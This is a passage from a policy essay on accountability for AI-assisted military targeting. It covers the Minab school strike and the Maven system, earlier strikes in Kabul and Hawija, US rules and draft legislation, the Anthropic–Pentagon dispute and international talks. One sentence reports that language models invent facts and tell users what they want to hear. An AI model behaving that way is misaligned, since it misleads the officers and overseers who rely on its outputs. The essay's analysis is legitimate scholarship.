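After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't show that anyone had asked for it before the war. The change also means that Maven is now different from the system the planners used. To test the officials' claim, investigators would need the February version and the data it held.

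### The inquiries into Minab

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In public, Trump blamed Iran, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Pentagon would investigate "if that was our strike". In March a preliminary inquiry found that Central Command had made a targeting mistake using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Four months later Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

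In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told reporters in September that the investigation had been all but complete for several months. By October Hegseth's advisers were telling some staff that the report would be delayed until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was still under way.

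Members of Congress tried several ways to get the report. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon released it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), and in October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth. The House Armed Services Committee also added a clause to the annual defence bill that would give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, though the Pentagon could delay this by keeping the investigation open. The Senate's draft had a similar provision, but in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final bill (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

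In September a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and Lamerd, where a strike on a sports complex and homes killed 22 people. It concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school in Minab was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding is not legally binding, but prosecutors could use the evidence later. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt against a particular person, which would be hard to assemble from many small failures by different people.

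### Kabul and Hawija

Two earlier strikes, neither of which was reported to have used AI targeting, led to similar difficulties. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. Analysts believed the driver was preparing another bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a "righteous strike". The New York Times published evidence contradicting this on 10 September, and a week later the Pentagon admitted the mistake.

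Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November that he had found confirmation bias and poor communication but no breach of the law of war. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had apologised and testified to Congress about the withdrawal from Afghanistan. In December he accepted his commanders' recommendations, which did not include punishing anyone. The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help with relocation, without admitting legal liability.

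On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed part of the surrounding district, killing at least 70 civilians. Later that month the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, told parliament that she knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian deaths. The public learned otherwise more than four years later, in October 2019, from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC. By then Hennis-Plasschaert had resigned over a different matter, so her successor, Ank Bijleveld, had to answer for the false statement. She survived a vote of no confidence.

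An independent commission led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported only in 2025. It found that the Netherlands had depended on American intelligence and knew too little about the neighbourhood around the factory. Weeks later the defence ministry found video of the strike that it had previously said was lost.

| | Hawija, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | At least 70 | 10 | More than 150 |
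| Time until press reports contradicted the official account | Four years | 12 days | About a week |
| Main national inquiry | Independent commission, published | Air Force inspector general, summary published | Command investigation, unpublished |
| Punishment | No criminal charges | None | None announced |
| Money for victims | About €4 million for community projects, none for individuals | Condolence payments offered | Responsibility not publicly accepted |

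The Kabul strike did at least lead the Biden administration to build up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and Congress created a special office for the work in 2022. Hegseth cut those teams before the war with Iran.

AI would have made some of this investigative work harder. The War on the Rocks essay points out that investigators in the Kabul review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. An analyst could explain why a man loading water containers into a car had looked like a bomber. If a model had given Ahmadi's movements a high suspicion score, an investigator might have found only the score.

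Software can also preserve evidence. A system that keeps records as Maven does would have made it harder for the Dutch ministry to lose its video or for a minister not to know about the deaths. Better modelling of the explosion in Hawija might even have prevented the attack. But a small ally that relies on American intelligence would probably rely on an American model as well, and the Dutch parliament cannot summon the American officer who configured it.

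### The limits of each forum

A command investigation has the best access to secret files and to the people involved, but an officer appointed within the chain of command can't readily judge those at the top of it. Cooper ordered the Minab investigation, although his own command had carried out the strike. Bringing in an outside general helps, and the investigators were apparently willing to list causes that embarrassed their superiors. But the administration demanded an overwhelming first day and Hegseth cut the staff, and neither Cooper nor his investigator can discipline a defence secretary or a president.

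Such an inquiry may also have a narrow purpose. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, at a port that officers said was poorly protected. The Army's investigation recommended no disciplinary action, according to the Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. An official said investigators had set out to establish the facts and would have needed a different approach to look for wrongdoing. Witnesses may speak more freely to a fact-finding inquiry, but unless someone opens a second one, nobody determines who was at fault.

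Congress can impeach the secretary. In November 2026 Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced formal charges against Hegseth, called articles of impeachment, on which the Senate would try him. One accusation was that he had dismantled the system for limiting civilian casualties, and it cited Minab, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*. On 10 November the House voted by 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, which in effect ended the attempt. Before the elections the Speaker had called an early recess to avoid a vote on an earlier version, according to NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026).

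The vote is weak evidence of what the House thought of Minab, because the articles of impeachment also covered the legality of the war, the boat strikes, the capture of Venezuela's president and the treatment of a senator. Hegseth dismissed them all as policy disagreements. Warren Davidson, a Republican, thought scapegoating Hegseth would let Congress and Trump avoid their own responsibility. CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* reported that Massie was the only Republican to vote with the Democrats, so party loyalty mattered too.

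Party loyalty could instead encourage scrutiny from January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. They have promised to investigate Hegseth's Pentagon. Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the two armed services committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committees can subpoena documents and question officers under oath. In September, witnesses already told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

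Courts have offered victims of American strikes very little. The statute that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from combat in wartime. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought for two Yemenis killed by a drone in 2012, because judging the strike would mean second-guessing a political decision. Judges had at first dismissed Clifford Johnson's challenge to launch on warning on similar grounds. One of the judges in the Yemen case, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed with the result, which left the families to rely on congressional oversight, but wrote separately that this oversight was "a joke".

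Some European courts have been more willing to judge such cases. In 2022 a district court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch state owed compensation for bombing a walled compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not adequately shown why it treated the compound as a military target. If other courts followed this reasoning, a ministry that could not explain why its software had flagged a building might lose the case. Officials would then have a financial reason to keep good records.

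Relatives in Minab have no comparable route. The United States can make voluntary condolence payments, but the 2019 law on these payments required a commander to find that the recipient was friendly to the United States. Some of the children's parents reportedly served in the Revolutionary Guard's navy.

Voters can remove a government without having to prove anything. In a survey of more than 100,000 voters, about six in ten said attacking Iran had been the wrong decision, according to the Associated Press' *Hegseth calls Iran war necessary and waves off ‘the noise’*. The war and its economic effects contributed to heavy Republican losses in the midterms. But voters were judging the whole war, including its effect on energy prices, and did so without the Minab report. Trump cannot stand for a third term, and the people of Minab cannot vote in American elections.

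### Opaque software inside secret operations

The American law professor Ashley Deeks describes a further obstacle in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security work is already a black box to the public, which relies on legislators, judges, inspectors general and government lawyers to check that officials act lawfully and competently, give reasons and answer for mistakes. AI adds a second black box inside the first. Even an inspector with full security clearance may be unable to find out why a model ranked one building above another, and the officials who used the model may not know either.

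At Minab, the outer box has been the bigger obstacle so far. The published account focuses on an analyst's note in an unconnected system, a missing review and a list prepared in a hurry. A competent investigator can understand these without examining a neural network. The inner box matters for the narrower question of whether Maven merely passed on the site's old classification or gave the site a high rank that made people less likely to check it again. Answering that would take logs and technical tests as well as interviews.

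The government has serious reasons for secrecy. A full account of how Maven ranked the Guard's bases would help Iran hide those that remain. Publishing the kinds of images a model misreads would show any opponent how to disguise a missile launcher. Allies might share less intelligence if they expected it to appear in a congressional report, and witnesses might say less if they expected to be named.

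These reasons justify removing parts of a report, but they are weaker grounds for withholding the number of civilian-harm staff, the date of the last satellite image anyone checked or the rank of the officer who approved the target. Delaying publication until after an election would not protect a source or a method. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, said of the Minab report that the government should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. In the Kabul case, the Pentagon published its main findings within about ten weeks and later released video of the strike, after The New York Times sued for it.

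### Whom the public blames

Leaders would have a reason to favour AI if the public blamed the machine instead of them. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, told Arab News that such systems offer their users "plausible deniability" and make them feel less responsible for mistakes, which could make them more willing to use force. Researchers have tested the separate question of whether the public also blames those users less.

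In *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh describes a survey experiment about attacks that failed or killed civilians. When an autonomous weapon had carried out the attack, participants still held military and political leaders responsible, and also blamed the people who had designed and programmed the weapon.

Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019), in *AI in the Sky*, asked how people judge the machine itself. Their participants read about a strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child. Of those who read about an AI system, 72 per cent were comfortable judging its decision morally, compared with 51 per cent of those who read about an autonomous drone. More than 80 per cent of these participants thought the machine or a human pilot in the same position should launch the missile. But they blamed the two differently, apparently because they saw the pilot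 as part of a chain of command and were less sure that the machine was.

In a laboratory experiment without any military content, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found in *Hiding Behind Machines* that people who delegated a task to a machine could avoid punishment for the resulting harm more easily than people who delegated it to another person. The leaders in Walsh's scenarios did not escape so easily, perhaps because they had visible roles and a public duty.

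In all three experiments a machine acted or decided, whereas at Minab people approved a target after software had helped to prepare the list. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that in such cases the nearest human tends to take the blame for a failure of the whole system. If she is right, the public might blame the officer who approved the school as a target more than the minister who cut the staff meant to check it. Walsh's result can't settle that, because his participants did not have to choose between an approving officer, a supplier and a minister.

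Support for military AI is separate from blame, since a person can favour a system and still want someone punished when it fails. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured support among 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Its six uses combined lethal and non-lethal purposes with three levels of automation: decision support, a human in the loop and full autonomy. Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

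The best predictor of support for military uses of AI was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. The researchers were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country could not risk falling behind. A government that uses AI to recommend targets can therefore expect less public resistance than one that lets a machine fire by itself. The survey had no question about whom people would blame for a mistaken strike, and the interviews took place in January 2026, a month before the missiles hit Minab.

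## Who sets the limits on military AI: governments, legislatures or suppliers?

Because the public tolerates software that recommends targets, officials are left to make most of the rules. In the United States the main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The current text, from January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

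The directive requires an organisation that wants to develop an autonomous weapon to take it through a demanding review by senior officials or show that it qualifies for an exemption, as cyber weapons do. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. The revision left this core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Senator Ruben Gallego wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the procedures are meant to ensure that a weapon works as intended, stays within a set area and can be stopped (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon has said very little about which weapons have gone through the review.

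Maven falls mostly outside these rules because a person approves each target before anything fires. The directive does cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and some of these find or rank targets for the operator. But it treats them as weapons, and it does not clearly cover headquarters software that serves many weapons.

Suppose engineers install the same image-recognition model on a drone that attacks whatever the model identifies and in a headquarters, where it puts 300 buildings on a colonel's target list. The drone would normally need the senior review, but the headquarters tool probably wouldn't. Yet a school that the model mistakes for a barracks is in much the same danger in both cases if the colonel approves the list without checking.

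CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Maven would then need the kind of review a new missile gets, and perhaps another after each major change. Repeated reviews would be a burden because Maven changes often, but any change could alter what it flags.

Softer rules already apply to decision-support tools. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ten AI projects had applied them. Some of these projects identify targets or help with tactical decisions. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says most of the ten had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets. But officials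 on four projects said their requirements did not match the tenets, and three officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The office that teaches the tenets had permission to hire ten people but had filled three posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day".

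National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The order's aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

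The 90 days ran out in early September. In mid-September Oliverio still described the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's policy, and no replacement appears to have become public since. A law passed in 2023 requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so a few members of Congress might know of a revision before the public does.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

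Before Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January, a supplier could write limits into its contract by listing forbidden uses of its model, much as it does with civilian customers. The memorandum required suppliers to let the department put their models to "any lawful use", and implied that the department would reassess its own earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It also announced that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force.

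The word "lawful" excludes less than one might expect. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so a use that breaks it may still be legal. No American statute generally forbids autonomous weapons, and the law of war regulates attacks but does not specify how much a computer may contribute to them. For decision support, the main remaining limits are therefore the general duties to verify targets and spare civilians, plus whatever policy the secretary chooses to keep.

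Britain's rules are broader in one respect. Joint Service Publication 936, an internal directive the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI across the whole of defence, so it applies to a British targeting tool whether or not the tool is called a weapon. It also requires each major defence organisation to name a senior person responsible for AI. But ministers and officials can amend it without asking Parliament. A 2022 policy statement promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as loose as the American one. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined.

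### What Congress has enacted and what it has drafted

Congress can turn such policies into law and has done so in narrow cases, including the 1987 restriction on automatic missile defences and the statute that keeps the decision to engage a missile inside government. On military AI more generally, it has mostly asked the Pentagon for information.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the defence department to notify Congress when it waives the requirements of Directive 3000.09. The act also created a team to assess the AI models the department uses and a committee to study more advanced ones. The act sets no general rule on how much judgement a person must exercise before a strike.

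According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill for fiscal year 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and set out what is needed to meet that standard. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Defense Department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

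These sections deal with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they could apply to a system like Maven. The record-keeping rule would probably matter most, because it would allow an inquiry like the one into the Minab strike to establish why a building had appeared on a list. The requirement that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" is weaker, because an officer who approves 40 targets an hour without reading the files arguably meets it.

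The committee's draft limits the Pentagon only loosely. It endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on an office for realistic testing whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. It omits a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Its protections against surveillance of Americans are also less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

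Most of the text of the defence bill's AI rules came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, the text also took substantial parts of a proposal by Mark Kelly to keep human authority over lethal force. The Republican majority accepted the rules into the base text, which suggests that the idea of human judgement is not very partisan. The defence bill as a whole was more partisan, and Senate Democrats blocked it in July in protest at the war with Iran, which delayed the AI rules their own members had written.

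None of the Senate committee's rules on human judgement is law yet. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, as Greenberg Traurig records, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Negotiators were still working on a compromise in the second half of November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If Congress does not pass a final text before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again.

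Even if Congress enacted these limits, the administration might not follow them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* describes an administration that has denied Congress's authority to impose some parts of the 2026 act, or has refused to follow them. Congress can respond only by withholding money, demanding testimony or impeaching officials, because it can't send anyone to the Pentagon to enforce a statute.

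### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While officials and legislators left the limits vague, one supplier, Anthropic, had written some of its own. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for government users ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", among other things.

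In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop the restrictions so that it could use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two because it did not believe Claude was safe for either purpose. Neither restriction covered software that advises a person who then decides, such as Claude inside Maven.

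After months of failed negotiations, Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 to accept the department's terms within three days. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat, which treats Claude as too dangerous to use, is hard to reconcile with the second, which treats it as essential.

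Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth said military contractors could no longer do business with it. The attack on Iran began on 28 February. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

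The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic challenged the designation made under that law in California, along with Trump's order. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction temporarily blocking the government's measures. She thought Anthropic was likely to prove that officials had punished it for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold.

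The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged its designation under this law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges saw the company's likely harm as mainly financial and gave weight to the Pentagon's need to manage its purchases during a war (Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

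The final judgments also went opposite ways. On 27 August Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, finding that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, which counts as manipulating the product. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

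Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two laws are worded differently, which explains part of this split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reasoning about the other statute. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin was reviewing a wider set of measures, but the events were largely the same, and she found retaliation where the D.C. Circuit found none.

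On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the full court if necessary. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other agencies can still use Claude.

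### Who should have the last word?

The case for letting the government set the limits starts with elections. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question his defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. If suppliers set the limits, a commander could lose a tool mid-campaign because of a decision by people who answer to shareholders. Suppliers might also choose different limits, so what an army could do would depend on which contract it had signed. Katsas's majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear this. A supplier can also impose a new restriction without announcing it, by training it into the next version of the model.

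Amodei accepts much of that argument. He has said that the armed forces must make operational decisions, and that his two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The distinction only partly helps his case, because whether a country should fight with autonomous weapons is a high-level choice that belongs to political authority. A company that leaves targets to generals stays out of military command, but it still makes a political decision if it rules out a whole way of fighting.

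The better argument for the company is that declining to sell something isn't the same as governing. The Pentagon remained free to buy another model or build its own. Anthropic also knows things about Claude that a buyer cannot easily find out, so it helps the buyer by warning of failures before they happen. Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that today's best models are not reliable enough for them. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, gives reasons to take such warnings seriously. Language models invent facts and tell users what they want to hear, and an enemy can feed them false data. Failures can also lead a military to stop using a weapon, as in 2003, when the US military in effect took the Patriot system out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq after its batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft.

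Punishing a supplier for refusing military demands could discourage others from speaking up. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the court's majority turned a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches nearly every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

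Still, expertise is a good justification for only one of the two refusals. Engineers know better than a minister how often a model misidentifies a lorry, but they have no special standing to say how much surveillance a free country should allow, even if they also doubt that the model would do the job safely. Company limits are also fragile. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during a few months of negotiation. A new owner could drop the rest, or a competitor with fewer scruples could sell a model without them, and the public would have no vote on either.

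A statute would avoid both difficulties. It would bind every supplier and every defence secretary until Congress changed it, and Congress would have to debate it in public. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to put such limits in the 2027 defence act. Hegseth's memorandum strengthens the argument, because if contracts permit any lawful use, the department may do whatever Congress has not forbidden.

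A statute doesn't have to name models. It can require records, testing and a named approver for any system that proposes targets. That weakens the usual objection that legislation is too slow because Congress writes one defence act a year, and may not finish this year's, while suppliers release new models every few months. Scharre, who wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, calls it a fallacy that policies and ethical worries hold it back. He blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change.

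These three positions conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. Congress can set the general limits, the department can decide within them, and a company can decline to take part if it says so before anyone depends on its product. The dispute in court is mostly about a fourth question, whether the government may respond to a refusal by barring its other contractors from using the product in defence work. An elected government doesn't need that power to exercise its right to decide how it fights, although a department that had already built a supplier's model into its systems might feel it had no milder option.

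### Decision sovereignty, expertise and control

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the dispute to argue that states should buy AI without letting suppliers control its use. Wei and Shu call this decision sovereignty and divide it into six kinds of control. The right-hand column below shows how each one applies to a targeting system.

| Element | What the state controls | Example in targeting |
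|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Whether a chatbot's summary can support a strike |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles a task | Whether a second model checks the first |
| Version | When a model changes, and whether the old one can return | Whether an update may arrive during a campaign |
| Constraints | What the system refuses and when it refers a case upwards | The expected civilian deaths that send a strike to a general |
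| Audit | Logs and other records | Whether an inquiry can reconstruct a recommendation |
| Action | Final approval | Who may order the strike |

A supplier can weaken this control without bad intent. It may update a model, withdraw it, or keep its workings private, and over time staff may adapt their habits to what the product does well. Wei and Shu therefore want armed forces to treat models as replaceable parts, with the state owning the surrounding software that holds the limits, logs and approvals. If one company withdrew, another model could then take over under the same rules.

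The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and it promotes a design whose inner workings its authors keep secret. Its basic idea is still sensible, because a limit on civilian harm should not disappear when a ministry changes supplier. But models differ widely in the targets they choose, as Drinkall found in simulations, so a ministry that replaced one with another could change its conduct in war while keeping every rule the same. It would have to test the new model before relying on it, and an army at war may not have time.

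Decision sovereignty also does not specify who within the state is in control. Wei and Shu assign it to "a state or authorized military institution". A country could have all six kinds of control while a colonel set the civilian-harm limit and no minister ever saw it. They describe a threat from outside the government, but the merging of command can happen entirely within it.

Even a government that owns every layer of the software faces a trade-off between expertise and control. The supplier usually knows most about how a model fails, but the minister is accountable for what it does. Giving the supplier more say brings that knowledge into the decision but shifts power away from people voters can remove. If the supplier has no say, formal control returns to people who may not understand what they are approving. In Feaver's terms, a civilian now has two agents to monitor, an officer and a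 company, and the officer may depend on the company to explain the model.

A government can ease this trade-off by employing people who understand the models and don't work for the seller. The Pentagon seems to be moving the other way, with only three posts filled in its responsible AI office. "Any lawful use" gives officials more freedom to decide, so it matters more if they lack people who can tell them when a lawful use is a bad idea.

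### International commitments

Governments have also made promises to one another, but those that cover decision support are not binding. The one negotiation that might produce a binding text is about weapons.

| Commitment | Does it reach decision support? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Voluntary pledge |
| REAIM summit declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Voluntary pledge |
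| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Yes | Recommendation |
| First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | No | Recommendation |
| Review conference mandate, November 2026 | No | Agreement to draft an instrument, which may or may not bind |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons. States that join agree that senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, and that people who use or approve these systems should have enough training to resist automation bias. But it has no inspectors or penalties, and a government can stop following it without telling anyone.

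REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. Its voluntary declaration affirmed human responsibility and called for clear chains of command, testing and training. About 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, down from around 60 that endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 declaration.

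The UN General Assembly deals with military AI and autonomous weapons separately. In its December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain, it affirmed that international law applies to these systems throughout their life, including those that only advise. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are more demanding but narrower. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, called for negotiations on an instrument on these weapons.

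Those negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed.

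The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Both views have merit, because the parties have agreed to draft an instrument after more than ten years of talks, but any one of them can still keep it from becoming law.

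*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Gospel and Maven fall outside that description because they pass their proposals to a person. A treaty with that definition might give governments a reason to have an officer press an approval button for every system, because a few seconds of human attention could take a weapon outside the definition. The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to prohibit weapons that humans cannot "meaningfully" control. That wording would make this workaround harder, provided the experts could agree on how much the officer must know and how long the officer must spend reviewing a proposal.

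## Which reforms would keep decisions with people who must answer for them?

A rule that requires only an officer's approval is easy to satisfy without real oversight. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that this already happens with targeting systems, where a human stays formally in the loop while incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine that person's oversight. Researchers and policy institutes have therefore proposed rules for what should happen before and after the approval. Most of these proposals require a responsible human without specifying whether that should be a minister or a general, so they need some adapting before they can protect the line between political authority and military command.

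### Signing for the settings

An engineer who can change a number in the software without anyone having to defend it is in effect making policy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI decision support systems. Under their proposal, one person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, focuses on an earlier stage, when a commander sets a system's parameters, and wants an identifiable person named for every accepted risk. Wei and Shu propose state-controlled checks between a model's output and any action, and would let only authorised people turn an output into a decision.

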